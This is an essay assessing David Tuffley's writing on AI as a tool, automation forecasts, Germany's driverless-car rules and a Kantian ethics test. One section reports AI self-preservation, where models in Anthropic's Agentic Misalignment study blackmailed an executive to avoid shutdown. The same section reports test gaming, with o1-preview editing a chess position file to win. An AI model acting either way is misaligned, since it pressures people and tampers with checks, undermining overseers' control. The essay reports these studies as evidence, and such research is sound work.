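# David Tuffley's commentary on AI ethics and risk in The Conversation

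## Who David Tuffley is and how Tuffley understands AI

David Tuffley is a senior lecturer in applied ethics and cybersecurity at Griffith University in Queensland, Australia. He also writes about the social effects of technology for The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public and whose articles other outlets may republish. His topics there include automation and jobs, driverless cars and brain implants. The articles reflect his view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool and an extension of the person who uses it. He explained this view most fully in a 2019 essay.

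### Career and publications

Tuffley came to computing from the humanities. According to a biography from the World Science Festival, he studied psychology, anthropology and English literature at the University of Queensland in the 1980s and worked as an IT consultant in Australia and the United Kingdom before becoming an academic. He earned a master's degree in information systems and a doctorate in software engineering from Griffith. Integrity 20's speaker profile, *David Tuffley*, lists three years as a health surveyor in the Queensland towns of Ayr and Charleville, from 1978 to 1981. It also lists a 2016 panel on "moral machines".

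The figures for Tuffley's readership come from biographical notes. *David Tuffley*, a note on the website of Healthed, an Australian company that runs courses for doctors, puts the readership of Tuffley's Conversation articles at over 2.25 million and mentions reprints in the Washington Post and the Chicago Tribune. The note in Tuffley's textbook *Beyond Coding* (2025) gives a figure of 2.75 million, but this covers all of Tuffley's research and writing on how technology will change work and society. Neither note gives the number of articles or explains how readers were counted. The textbook note also credits Tuffley with more than 100 non-fiction books.

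The Conversation contributes to that reach by listing its authors' university posts and releasing articles under a Creative Commons licence, which lets other publishers reprint them if they credit the source. For example, the university website of Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors, carries his article *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* with a republication notice at the end. A trade site for the automation industry likewise reprints Tuffley's 2018 article on robots and jobs. An article's appearance on several sites is not evidence that several editors checked its claims.

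Much of Tuffley's recent writing on AI is for students. Griffith University announced in *New open access textbook* that *Beyond Coding* would be used in a course on professional practice in computing. A second textbook, Tuffley's *InfoTech Governance, Policy, Ethics & Law*, came out in July 2025 with a chapter on digital ethics and responsible AI that covers biased algorithms, whistleblower protection and AI art. Tuffley appears to have written no Conversation article on generative AI, which made AI an everyday subject for most readers after 2022.

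### Narrow, general and generative AI

Narrow AI performs one kind of task. Tuffley's *We should learn to work with robots and not worry about them* (2018) gives the example of smartphone navigation software, which finds routes better than the phone's owner but can do nothing else. General AI usually means AI that would match people across the whole range of mental tasks, but in 2018 Tuffley described it as "superior to the spectrum of human intelligence", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. He placed it many decades away, an estimate that is more plausible given this higher standard.

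Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Developers train generative AI on enormous quantities of real people's writing, art and music, as The Ethics Centre's *Ask an ethicist* explains.

These systems fit badly into the 2018 division. "What we have is 'narrow AI'" was a fair description of a route finder or a chess program. In 2026, The Ethics Centre's *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* described a single system that could write an essay, book a flight, send emails and run experiments, and "narrow" is not a fair description of that. Its author had for decades expected superhuman machine intelligence to arrive in their grandchildren's lifetime, but had abandoned that timeline about a year earlier.

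### The essay of 2019

Tuffley states this position most fully in *Human Intelligence + Artificial Intelligence = Human Potential* (2019), written for a special issue of the *Griffith Journal of Law & Human Dignity*. Tuffley argues that AI is neither good nor bad in itself but "simply a tool, an extension of human intelligence", whose value depends on how people choose to use it. Tuffley grants that the uses may be terrible, citing rogue autonomous weapons, but holds that people can manage such risks and that the benefits outweigh them.

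The essay conflates "tool" and "extension", which are different claims. A hammer is a tool, but no one thinks it is part of the carpenter. An extension, in the sense Tuffley needs, is to some degree part of the person.

Tuffley argues that a person who depends heavily on a phone is already a "functional cyborg", a blend of human and technology, because people can extend their minds into a device without an implant. Equipment that used to be separate and expensive, such as satellite navigation units and video-conferencing systems, has become software on a phone. Many people look at that phone a hundred times a day, including last thing at night and first thing in the morning.

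The essay cites *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in a footnote to this last step. Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that if we say Inga has a belief about the address before she recalls it, we should say Otto has one too, stored partly on paper. The argument applies to the notebook, though not to every useful object, because Otto always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the entries as true when he wrote them, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was essential.

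A phone's address book meets these conditions fairly well. The hundred glances a day are weaker evidence, since a person may depend on something, such as a bus, that is no part of their thinking. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have similarly objected to Clark and Chalmers that a close causal link between a mind and an object does not make the object part of the mind. The argument is weaker still for generative AI, because Otto's notebook contains what he once knew, whereas a chatbot produces sentences that its user never thought and may be unable to check. Jathan Sadowski, who studies emerging technologies at Monash University, made a related complaint in the Otago Daily Times' *Retain your scepticism of AI*. He said that people who hand over the writing of essays and news stories "become editors for the machine" when the machine was supposed to be an editor for them. He also denied that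 such systems are "neutral" technologies, as their sellers present them. If a product's design pushes people towards one way of working, the design determines some of the product's effect before any user decides what to do with it, which counts against the idea that use alone determines value.

Tuffley next compares AI with electricity, borrowing the comparison from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. A century ago, manufacturers added electric motors to machines that people had worked by hand, and the results included the washing machine and the refrigerator. Tuffley expects firms to similarly put chips into everyday objects, connect them to the internet and supply them with AI from distant computers at little or no cost, creating new industries and jobs. This forecast of AI's spread has held up well, but the comparison gives less support to the thesis that AI is a tool. Someone who switches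 on an electric motor knows what will happen. The comparison cannot settle whether AI is equally predictable, which is the point in dispute.

Tuffley then turns to transport, suggesting that in the time a walker covers eight kilometres, a driver might cover 800 and an airline passenger 8,000. The machine multiplies what the person can do, but the driver or pilot is still responsible for what the vehicle does. From this he draws a legal principle about "augmented" people, discussed below with driverless cars. The comparison works when someone is at the wheel, but it does not show who is responsible for what a driverless car does, though somebody surely is. Webb (2026), in *AI What is it*, a set of lecture slides from Monash University, illustrates this "unclear chain of accountability" with an incident from San Bruno, California. Police there pulled over a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal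 U-turn but issued no ticket, because their citation books had no box for a robot.

In the essay's last supporting argument, Tuffley traces the fear of AI to science fiction, a genre that developed alongside the Industrial Revolution. He reads H. G. Wells's *War of the Worlds* as turning anxiety about technology into an outside enemy, and sees the same pattern in *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Black Mirror*, whose audience, he says, has an "apparently insatiable appetite for scaremongering". He contrasts these stories with the many AI systems that already work safely in phones, transport, finance and medicine. He still values the genre and defends Ursula Le Guin, Isaac Asimov and others against the critic Darko Suvin, to whom he attributes the view that science fiction is a low-grade "paraliterature". He also credits Jules Verne with shaping both the nuclear submarine and the Moon landing.

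Verne's example fits awkwardly with Tuffley's argument. If novels about submarines and Moon rockets came before real ones, an idea's appearance in fiction is no evidence that it will stay there. Tracing a fear to its source also doesn't show that it is mistaken, since films may have taught people to worry about something that does deserve worry. In February 2025, Salmon put the belief that general AI is just science fiction first in his list of comforting myths. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, in *Scientific American*, reports the same warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who worked at Google for many years. But the remark it quotes is about the difficulty of stopping "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Tuffley could accept all of that, because a fear of misuse treats AI as a tool, and he would still have to answer the fear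 of a system that does harm nobody asked for.

### Does AI only do what people tell it to do?

In the 2018 article, Tuffley responded to that fear by stating flatly that AI is merely a tool and that "it only does what we tell it to do and nothing more". He was more guarded in the 2019 essay, where he said that people write the underlying code and that it is "questionable" whether AI could be capable of malice independently of its programming.

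The statement is close to true for older software. A programmer who builds a route finder writes a procedure that treats the roads as a network, gives each stretch a travel time, and searches for the path with the smallest total. If the program sends a driver into a lake, an engineer can look for the wrong map entry or faulty line of code, because the program was following what people had written, even if they didn't intend the result.

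A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is made differently. Its developers write code that describes how it learns. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Further training then rewards answers that human raters approve of or that pass automatic tests. Nobody writes a rule for how the model should treat a customer or react to bad news. The developers choose the material and the rewards, and the behaviour is whatever the training produces. For instance, a reward for passing a test may teach a model to solve the problem or to tamper with the test.

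So "what we tell it" includes at least the training and the instruction a user types in afterwards, and neither is the same as what the developers intended. Two experiments from 2025 show why it matters to check the instructions. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win a game against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position to put its opponent in a lost position. Its developers probably would not have wanted that, but the model had arguably followed the instruction to win. Tuffley's essay allows for such cases by listing "taking instructions too literally" among the risks of AI. The chess result therefore does not refute the 2018 statement, but it makes the statement much less reassuring.

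The other experiment is harder to reconcile with Tuffley's view. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues had sixteen models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Without being told to blackmail anyone, many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. This happened both when the researchers had given the model a goal that clashed with the company's new plans and when the model faced only replacement, without such a clash. A defender of Tuffley might trace the blackmail to the assigned goal in the first case, but that would not explain the second. When the researchers added explicit instructions, including one against using personal information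 as leverage, blackmail became much rarer but did not stop.

The researchers staged these situations to leave the model few other options, and they reported no such case from ordinary use. The rates in the experiment therefore don't show how often a deployed system would behave this way. But a single exception is enough to contradict a claim containing the words "only" and "nothing more", and some of the models did something their instructions forbade.

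Tuffley has a good reply, which is to give up the claim that AI does what people tell it but keep the claim that people are responsible for what it does. The thesis that AI is a tool includes both claims, but the second can be true without the first. We hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite the owner never ordered. Similarly, a company that trains a model, knows that training is an unreliable way to instil good conduct, and sells the model anyway can be held responsible for that decision. The blackmail experiment does not shift the blame from the company to the software.

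Tuffley's textbooks already lean this way. *Professional Ethics & Responsibility*, the ethics chapter in *Beyond Coding*, warns students that AI and similar technologies can cause "tremendous harm" as well as solve problems, and that the effects of what they build may spread in ways they do not expect. In the other textbook, the module *Meta-Cognition, Ethical Decision Making, Ethical Theories* treats taking responsibility for one's work, and not blaming others when things go wrong, as part of professional competence. It also calls technology itself unethical when it dehumanises people, which is hard to reconcile with "neither good, nor bad in and of itself" unless it is shorthand for the technology's effects. The driver and the pilot in the 2019 essay were users responsible for a machine they controlled, whereas the textbooks are written for the people who build the machine. With a trained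 model, the builders are the ones who can test it before release and hold it back.

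## Will AI take people's jobs? The articles of 2015 and 2018

In 2018, Tuffley argued that AI is a tool and that workers who learn to use it should therefore be better off. He had been much more worried in 2015, when he cited several forecasts of how many jobs machines would take. The target date of one forecast has now passed, and another's is four years away.

### The forecasts of 2015

In *Job survival in the age of robots and intelligent machines* (2015), Tuffley wrote that nobody had yet thought of around 65% of the jobs people would be doing in ten years, a figure he credited to the US Department of Labor. The Washington Post ran the article that January as "In 10 years, your job might not exist", and The Week summarized it as *Most current jobs won't exist in 10 years*. The Week's headline follows from the 65% figure. If 65% of future jobs are new, the old ones make up 35%, and total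 employment would have to grow by 43% in a decade for even half of the old jobs to survive.

The ten years ended in January 2025 and the forecast was wrong. Most people still work in occupations that a reader in 2015 would have recognised. The source of the figure was also doubtful. Tuffley's links lead to a festival's blog post and to a Department of Labor report from the time of Alexis Herman, who left office as labor secretary in January 2001. If the forecast came from that report, its deadline had passed before he repeated it. His careers advice didn't fit the forecast either, since he listed nurses, schoolteachers, lawyers, bricklayers and carpenters among the occupations likely to be in demand. Ron Johnston, another contributor to The Conversation, was closer in *Are you ready for the jobs of the future?* (2016). He expected most job titles to stay the same while the work itself changed.

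By May 2015 Tuffley was gloomier. In *We need new jobs as the machines do more of our work* (2015), he cited an Oxford University estimate that computers could replace 47% of US jobs within two decades. He added that 3D printers might be able to make almost anything in five to ten years, but they still can't. He wanted retraining for the unemployed and more business use of published government data, and he saw a "widening credibility gap" in the belief that everything would somehow work out.

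The following month Tuffley wrote about Australia, where the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a research body whose members are mostly large businesses and organisations, had just published a study of the future workforce. His article, *Australia must prepare for massive job losses due to automation*, reported predictions that "up to five million jobs are likely to be automated by 2030". That was nearly 40% of Australian jobs at the time, and he put the share at risk above 60% in parts of rural and regional Australia.

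### How the CEDA study reached its figures

The numbers come from a chapter of CEDA's *Australia's future workforce?* (2015) by Hugh Durrant-Whyte and four colleagues, who adapted the Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne first labelled US occupations as automatable or not, based on their judgement of where technology was heading. They also described occupations by nine features, such as how much creativity, dexterity or negotiation the work needs. A statistical program learned which features went with which label, and then estimated each occupation's probability of automation.

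Durrant-Whyte's team matched the 702 US occupations to Australian ones through an international classification, averaging the features where several occupations merged into one. They trained their own program on the US data, ran it on the Australian occupations, and applied the results to the 11,642,600 jobs Australians held in November 2014. The program gave 39.6% of those jobs a probability of 0.7 or more, which the team called high. Another 18.4% were in the medium band, between 0.3 and 0.7, and 41.6% were below that.

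So the high group contained about 4.6 million jobs. CEDA's foreword rounded this to "almost five million" with a high probability of being replaced. The press release, CEDA's *More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years* (2015), changed both the number and the likelihood, to "more than five million" jobs with a "moderate to high likelihood of disappearing". This doesn't match the chapter, where the high and medium groups total about 6.8 million jobs, or 58% of all jobs. The release still gave the share as almost 40%.

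Tuffley's "likely to be automated" is milder than CEDA's "gone", and it fairly describes a probability above 0.7. But the researchers were estimating how susceptible jobs were to automation. The original labels were opinions about what machines would be able to do, and the later steps did not account for the price of the machines, the law or customers' preferences. The researchers also warned readers against too much pessimism because they had not counted any new jobs, but Tuffley left that warning out.

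The regional figure is the average probability across all jobs in a local area, whereas the national 40% is the share of jobs that passed a threshold. On the researchers' map, which they called "very preliminary", the highest regional averages are a little above 0.6, mostly in places that depend on mining. Comparing the two figures, as both CEDA and Tuffley did, exaggerates how much worse off the regions were.

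Other researchers got much lower numbers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were potentially automatable (Morton, 2017, *The robots are coming*, New Zealand Herald). It looked at the tasks within each job, and most jobs mix tasks a machine could do with tasks it couldn't. *Mechanical boon*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Innovation and Science, used the Oxford approach with Osborne's help and found that the workforce had become less susceptible to automation over time, because employers had already automated many of the most susceptible jobs. Johnston pointed out that the business analyst Phil Ruthven, elsewhere in CEDA's volume, counted 146,800 jobs lost and 944,500 created in the five years to June 2014.

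### Innovation funding and the Danish model

In June 2015, Tuffley first proposed more money for research. CEDA's chief executive had complained that the federal government was giving its five Industry Growth Centres A$190 million over four years, while Britain's equivalent was to get almost A$3 billion. Britain had less than three times Australia's population, which was not enough to explain the gap. Tuffley also wanted universities to teach students to think like an "innovative change agent" who welcomes change and looks ahead, but neither proposal does much for a fifty-year-old who has lost a job because a factory closed.

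Denmark lets employers hire and fire easily, pays decent unemployment benefits, and puts serious effort into retraining. In the CEDA volume, Andrew Scott of Deakin University explains that workers who lose their jobs must start retraining soon afterwards, and can afford to because insurance replaces around 90% of a low-paid worker's wage. The state must in turn provide courses worth taking. Scott reported that Denmark was spending nearly eight times as much public money as Australia on such programmes.

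Scott's main example is the Lindø shipyard in Odense, which closed in early 2012 with the loss of an estimated 8,000 direct and indirect jobs. The government paid for retraining and put 37 million kroner into turning the site into a renewable energy centre, reasoning that shipbuilders could build wind turbines. Scott describes the plans in detail but does not say how many of the workers found jobs. He also notes that Denmark had lower unemployment than Australia in all but one of the 14 years of growth before the financial crisis reached it in 2009, though many things besides training affect that rate. His better evidence is that 17 of 19 studies found benefits from Denmark's wage subsidies to private employers.

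Tuffley assured readers that Australia already shared Denmark's values of "mutual obligation", under which society looks after people and they contribute what they can. In Scott's account, the two countries were much less alike. Australia paid very low benefits and sent unemployed people to work-for-the-dole projects that taught them little. Scott judged that Australia already had the flexible hiring and firing but lacked the other two parts, which cost more.

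The case for the Danish model doesn't depend on the forecast of five million. Car makers were already leaving Australia in 2015, for reasons that had little to do with AI, and their workers needed retraining whether or not the forecast came true.

### The change of tone in 2018

Tuffley opened his February 2018 article by complaining about futurists who "parade educated guesses as fact". He cited MIT Technology Review's table of 19 reports on automation and jobs. Some forecasts were for a few million jobs lost and others for hundreds of millions, and one futurist forecast a billion by 2022. Tuffley preferred the research firm Gartner's prediction that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs by 2020 and create 2.3 million, a net gain of 500,000. He concluded that "no one knows" what the real total will be.

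That conclusion is sensible, and it also applies to the forecasts he repeated in 2015. But it does not support the article's advice to stop worrying, because if no one knows the total, it could be bad. Gartner's net gain of 500,000 jobs also includes 1.8 million lost jobs, and the people who lose them may not be able to do any of the 2.3 million new ones.

Tuffley's historical example has the same gap. When personal computers reached office desks in the 1980s, firms closed their typing pools, and newspapers and talkback radio lamented the loss. The new computer industry then created more jobs than the typing pools had lost. He wrote that the typists' skills were "in more demand than ever", since everyone now uses a keyboard. But few employers pay for a typist when all their staff can type. Tuffley knew this in January 2015, when he listed word processor typists and data entry clerks among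 shrinking occupations. In the CEDA volume, the economists Jeff Borland and Michael Coelli found that middle-skill work had lost a large share of Australian employment over about fifty years, which they traced to computers taking over routine tasks. Phil Lewis, another contributor, found that the labour market as a whole had absorbed such changes well, but that unskilled young people and older men from manufacturing had often failed to find new work.

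The best argument in the 2018 article is that a job that can be automated won't necessarily be. Employers may keep people on because they are cheaper or because customers prefer them. Tuffley himself wants a human doctor sitting across from him. In the 2019 essay he added that governments would find it politically dangerous to put breadwinners out of work. The CEDA figures omit these reasons for keeping people on. However, we can't use the argument to estimate how many jobs will survive. Some of the reasons are also weaker than others, since a worker who keeps a job only because the machine costs more will lose it when the price falls.

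Tuffley did not change his mind on the central point between 2015 and 2018. In January 2015 he had already written that "Some jobs will always be done by people", and he gave nearly the same reasons as in 2018. He had also told Morton in March 2017 that the ability to automate a job does not mean anyone will. In all the articles he praises the same human skills, such as creativity and problem solving. But he accepted forecasts in 2015 and distrusted them by 2018, and his view of what anyone needed to do changed as well. In 2015 he asked the government for research money, decent benefits and retraining. In 2018 he asks individuals to keep up their skills and use the current technology, and he no longer mentions Denmark. This is a substantive change, because someone who loses a job needs benefits whether or not the total number of jobs in the country rises.

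### The leukaemia diagnosis in Tokyo

Tuffley used a medical case to show people and AI working together. In January 2015 a hospital affiliated to the University of Tokyo admitted a woman, and doctors diagnosed her with acute myeloid leukaemia, according to Asian Scientist's *IBM's Watson Detected Rare Leukemia In Just 10 Minutes* (2016). Chemotherapy worked at first, but the doctors noticed a problem with her recovery. They turned to Watson, the IBM system famous for winning the television quiz *Jeopardy*. The Conversation's *AI can excel at medical diagnosis* describes how a team under Arinobu Tojo had given Watson 20 million cancer studies. Watson compared the patient's data with these studies and identified a different, rare leukaemia in ten minutes.

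Tuffley told this story three times, and the details changed. In The Conversation's *How can doctors use technology to help them diagnose?*, from October 2016, he wrote that an AI had succeeded where a team of skilled doctors had not, and called it Japan's first reported case of AI saving a life. By 2018 he was calling it the first recorded case anywhere and crediting "the combination of human doctors and a diagnostic AI". Sharing the credit is defensible, since the doctors spotted the problem, supplied the data and gave the treatment. But a single success cannot show that such teams do better than doctors alone. To judge that, we would need to know how often Watson was wrong and how often doctors accepted its mistakes.

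IBM's larger medical project did badly. In the CEDA volume, two IBM employees had listed the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas among the hospitals helping to develop Watson. MD Anderson had put its Watson project on hold by early 2017, a year before Tuffley's article on robots and jobs. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. This doesn't invalidate the diagnosis in Tokyo, but Watson was a poor choice to represent the future of medicine.

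### Employment and generative AI up to 2026

Tuffley seems to have published no articles on AI and work or on AI in education since 2019, so his argument about jobs predates a great deal of change in the technology.

Australian employment has grown. EconoTimes' *Australian Employment Falls 43,500 While Trend Employment Adds 7,200* (2026) gives the total for October 2026 as 14,738,600, about 3.1 million or 27% more than in the month the CEDA study used. Anyone who read "five million jobs gone" as a forecast of mass unemployment was mistaken. The study itself is harder to test because it did not count new jobs, the population has grown, and its 10-to-15-year period runs until 2030. A proper test would follow each occupation to see whether the ones with high probabilities shrank.

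The most recent figures are weaker. Unemployment reached 4.9% in October, the highest for five years, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026). Employment had also fallen the month before. Xinhua's *Australian unemployment rate rises to 5-year high* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank expects unemployment of 5.0% in mid-2028, which would be a mild deterioration, far from the losses people feared in 2015. The bank also raised interest rates in early November, and higher rates tend to reduce hiring, so any effect of AI will be hard to identify in the national totals.

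Most evidence that AI is affecting employment still consists of claims by companies and consultants. In June, ABC News (2026) reported the consultancy Deloitte's view that employment was still growing but that AI was starting to slow hiring. Deloitte listed 82 occupations that AI was likely to disrupt, and others, such as life scientists, for which it expected AI to increase demand. In the United States, the payments company Block cut around 4,000 jobs, and its head, Jack Dorsey, openly gave AI as the reason. Garlick (2026), in *The pressing question is no longer if AI will reshape jobs*, treats this as one of the first prominent cases of its kind. It is hard to know how much weight to give Dorsey's explanation, because a company that wants to cut costs has an interest in describing the cuts as progress.

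Tuffley's idea of which jobs were at risk has clearly aged. He expected AI to take the "dirty, dull or dangerous" ones, like inspecting sewers or welding in toxic fumes. Since 2022 researchers have mostly pointed to writers, analysts and software developers, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026). In 2015 Tuffley had listed web developers and several kinds of analyst among the growing occupations. The same article describes a new study suggesting that AI may next affect a different part of the workforce, because AI developers now expect much of its improvement to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

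An example in the 2019 essay conflicts with his list. Large law firms employ junior lawyers to search through documents before a trial, and Tuffley was pleased that small firms could now use AI to do the work of many juniors in a fraction of the time. He presented this as help for lawyers. It does help small firms, but the work was neither dirty nor dangerous, and it gave new graduates a way into the profession. Durrant-Whyte's team had described the same technology in 2015 as a threat to legal clerks.

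If AI does reduce that kind of work, young people will probably be affected first. Unemployment among Australians aged 15 to 24 was 11.3% in October 2026, compared with an average of 9.2% since May 2022, though the Australian Bureau of Statistics does not attribute the rise to AI. The Danish model would need some adjustment to help young people who have never been hired, because its retraining starts when a worker loses a job.

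## Germany's driverless-car rules, AI ethics and regulation

In a 2017 article for The Conversation, Tuffley summarised 20 ethical guidelines for automated driving that Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, had just presented to the cabinet. Tuffley called them solidly reasoned and thought it would be no bad thing if other countries followed Germany. His summary is mostly accurate, but it is wrong about what a car should do in an emergency.

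### What the guidelines say

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote the guidelines. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, led the 14-member panel, which included philosophers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The guidelines were advisory, but according to Traffic Technology Today, the cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them.

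Tuffley reported correctly that a car must protect people before animals and property. The commission had doubts about this rule because damage to property can also hurt people, for example if a car hits a road tanker and causes an oil spill. It kept the rule because the rule was workable and would help in most cases. Tuffley was also right that a car may not choose between victims by age, gender or other personal characteristics, and that it must record whether the person or the computer is in control. The idea that drivers might scan their licences before setting off seems to be his own.

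Tuffley overstated the moral case for self-driving cars. In his account, governments have a duty to use them because they will save lives. The German commission wrote that introducing them might be a duty, but it objected to forcing people to use them and denied that safety always comes before freedom.

Tuffley also wrote that an independent federal agency should investigate accidents "to determine liability". The commission suggested an independent agency that would instead collect lessons from accidents. The difference matters because a manufacturer has less reason to be frank with an investigator who is deciding whether it must pay.

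Tuffley's most serious mistake concerns dilemmas. He wrote that when a decision is too morally ambiguous for the software, the car swiftly transfers control to the person in the driver's seat, who makes the final decision and is responsible for it. If that person does nothing, the car tries to stop. The commission wanted nearly the opposite. Under Rule 17, cars should almost never need to hand over control abruptly, and under Rule 19, a car in an emergency must reach a safe condition without human help. A car that can no longer drive safely may hand over control if it gives the driver enough time. If there is no time, the car keeps control. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, also ruled out sudden handovers in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM.

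Tuffley may have been misled by Rule 8, where the commission wrote that software cannot replace the judgement of "a responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements". That is a reason not to program a car with rules for whose life to save, but it doesn't follow that the car should leave the decision to a driver who wasn't watching the road a second earlier. Tuffley's version would also make that driver responsible for the outcome, whereas Rules 10 and 11 shift much of the responsibility from motorists to manufacturers and operators.

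### Do the rules make the trolley problem irrelevant?

In the usual version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Many people would pull the lever, but most of them would not let a surgeon kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Philosophers disagree about what makes the two cases different.

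Tuffley wrote that the German guidelines make the trolley problem "irrelevant" insofar as software may not rank people by their worth. But in the usual version all six people are strangers, and the difficulty is whether saving five justifies killing one. A ban on using personal features settles only variants that compare people's worth, such as a choice between a child and an old man.

The commission gave a complicated answer to whether a car should turn aside and kill one person to save five. It accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, as long as it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Suppose six people are equally likely to be in any of six positions, five in the car's path and one where it would turn. If the car always drives on, each person has a five in six chance of dying. If it always turns aside, the chance is one in six. Before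 knowing their positions, all six would therefore want the car to turn aside, including the one who ends up standing alone. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people nobody can yet identify.

On real roads, people are not equally likely to be in each position. People who usually walk alone would more often be the one person than people who walk in groups, so the rule would not lower everyone's risk equally.

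The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It followed a 2006 constitutional court judgment on shooting down hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for the sake of others. The commission thought the answer might differ if several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, but its members could not agree on this and asked for more research. So a car should probably not swerve into a bystander to save five people, but if it is skidding towards all six and can only choose whom to miss, the number of people saved may matter. Lütge sounded more certain in the TUM interview, where he said the commission had concluded that reducing casualties can be justified. He added that severity matters too, and that a car should graze several people rather than kill one.

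Conflicts between passengers and pedestrians are no easier to resolve. Under Rule 9, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't, so a car may not mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passenger. But the commission also refused to require a car's user to die for others. Lütge considered a car on a narrow road with a sheer drop on one side and a child ahead. He said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as effectively as possible. If it can't stop in time, it hits the child. A defender of this answer could say that failing to stop in time is less bad than steering someone over a cliff, but the trolley problem is about whether such a distinction holds.

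A better reason to give the problem less attention is that good engineering can prevent most such situations. The commission put prevention first, asking for cars that drive defensively and anticipate hazards. Ordinary driving still involves choices about who bears a risk. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) mentions the distance a car keeps from cyclists and trucks. A car that gives a truck more room may have to pass closer to a cyclist, and this will happen far more often than a choice between two deaths.

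### German law after the guidelines

Germany passed its Act on Autonomous Driving in July 2021. An earlier amendment to the Road Traffic Act covered cars that share the driving with a person. The 2021 act covers "level four" vehicles, which do all the driving within a defined area. Kriebitz and colleagues describe it as the first comprehensive national law of its kind.

These vehicles need no driver, so there may be nobody on board to decide what the car should do in a dilemma. The act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle from a distance and approve certain manoeuvres. If a fault occurs, the car stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights. Owners must maintain and update their vehicles, and manufacturers must assess risks and detect hacking. The vehicle stores data, which the Federal Motor Transport Authority can request to study accidents.

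For unavoidable crashes, the act gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. Kriebitz and colleagues, who include Lütge, found this less detailed than the guidelines. The act does not define a personal characteristic, so it is unclear whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone who is obeying the law. They also wanted a clear statement on whether a car may consider the number of potential victims. They thought public authorities should decide this because car makers lack the legitimacy. These questions were not yet urgent because the act mainly concerned public and company vehicles in limited areas.

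### Three questions adapted from Kant

In the 2019 essay, Tuffley proposed a test of his own for any use of technology. He based it on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow, and that we should never treat people merely as a means. Tuffley's test has three questions:

1. Would it be acceptable if everyone did it?
2. Will the technology harm, diminish or dehumanise anyone, including strangers?
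3. Have the people it will affect given informed consent?

Tuffley then writes that a "no" to any of these questions arguably makes the use unethical. He can't have meant this, because an ethical use needs a "no" to the question about harm and a "yes" to the other two. Read literally, his rule would make every harmless technology unethical, and would allow a harmful one if people had consented and it would be acceptable for everyone to use it.

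Even the corrected test is very strict. Driverless cars will kill some people even if they are much safer than human drivers, and pedestrians have not consented to the risk, so the cars fail the test, as do ordinary cars. The German commission avoided this result by asking whether automated cars do less harm than human drivers. Tuffley reasons the same way elsewhere in the essay, saying that if a technology saves a million lives for every one it takes, we should reduce the risk and not ban the technology. That argument is utilitarian and conflicts with a test whose requirements he calls unconditional. He doesn't reconcile the two, though he could by limiting the test to harm that developers could reasonably avoid.

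Tuffley gave a shorter test in an article for Griffith University. It requires that people know the consequences of using a technology and consent to them, and that the technology not harm its user. This version omits the confusing "no", but it protects only the user. It may suit a brain implant, whose user takes most of the physical risk, but not a driverless car, which can also hit pedestrians.

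### A deepfake of a politician

A deepfake is AI-made video, image or sound that falsely shows a real person doing or saying something. Suppose a campaign worker makes a video of a rival candidate confessing to bribery and posts it the night before an election. If everyone did this, people would stop believing such videos and the trick would stop working, which is close to Kant's own argument against false promises. The video also harms the candidate, who has not consented, and misleads voters, so it fails all three questions. Tuffley's misstated rule happens to lead to the same conclusion, because two of the answers are "no". His shorter test works less well because the user of the technology is the campaign worker, who knows the consequences and isn't harmed.

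Software can't be relied on to expose the fake in time. Researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes, according to CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025).

A real Australian case is harder to judge. Bond University's *When seeing is no longer believing* describes deepfake videos of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, that Senator David Pocock released in September 2024. Pocock wanted to highlight the risks of the technology, according to Furze's *We Need to Talk About Deepfakes* (2024). If viewers know such a video is fake, it does little harm, and we might accept everyone making videos like it. But presumably neither leader consented, so the videos fail Tuffley's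 test. Much political satire would fail for the same reason, since cartoonists don't ask the politicians they draw for permission. The consent question needs an exception for criticism of public figures that does not deceive anyone.

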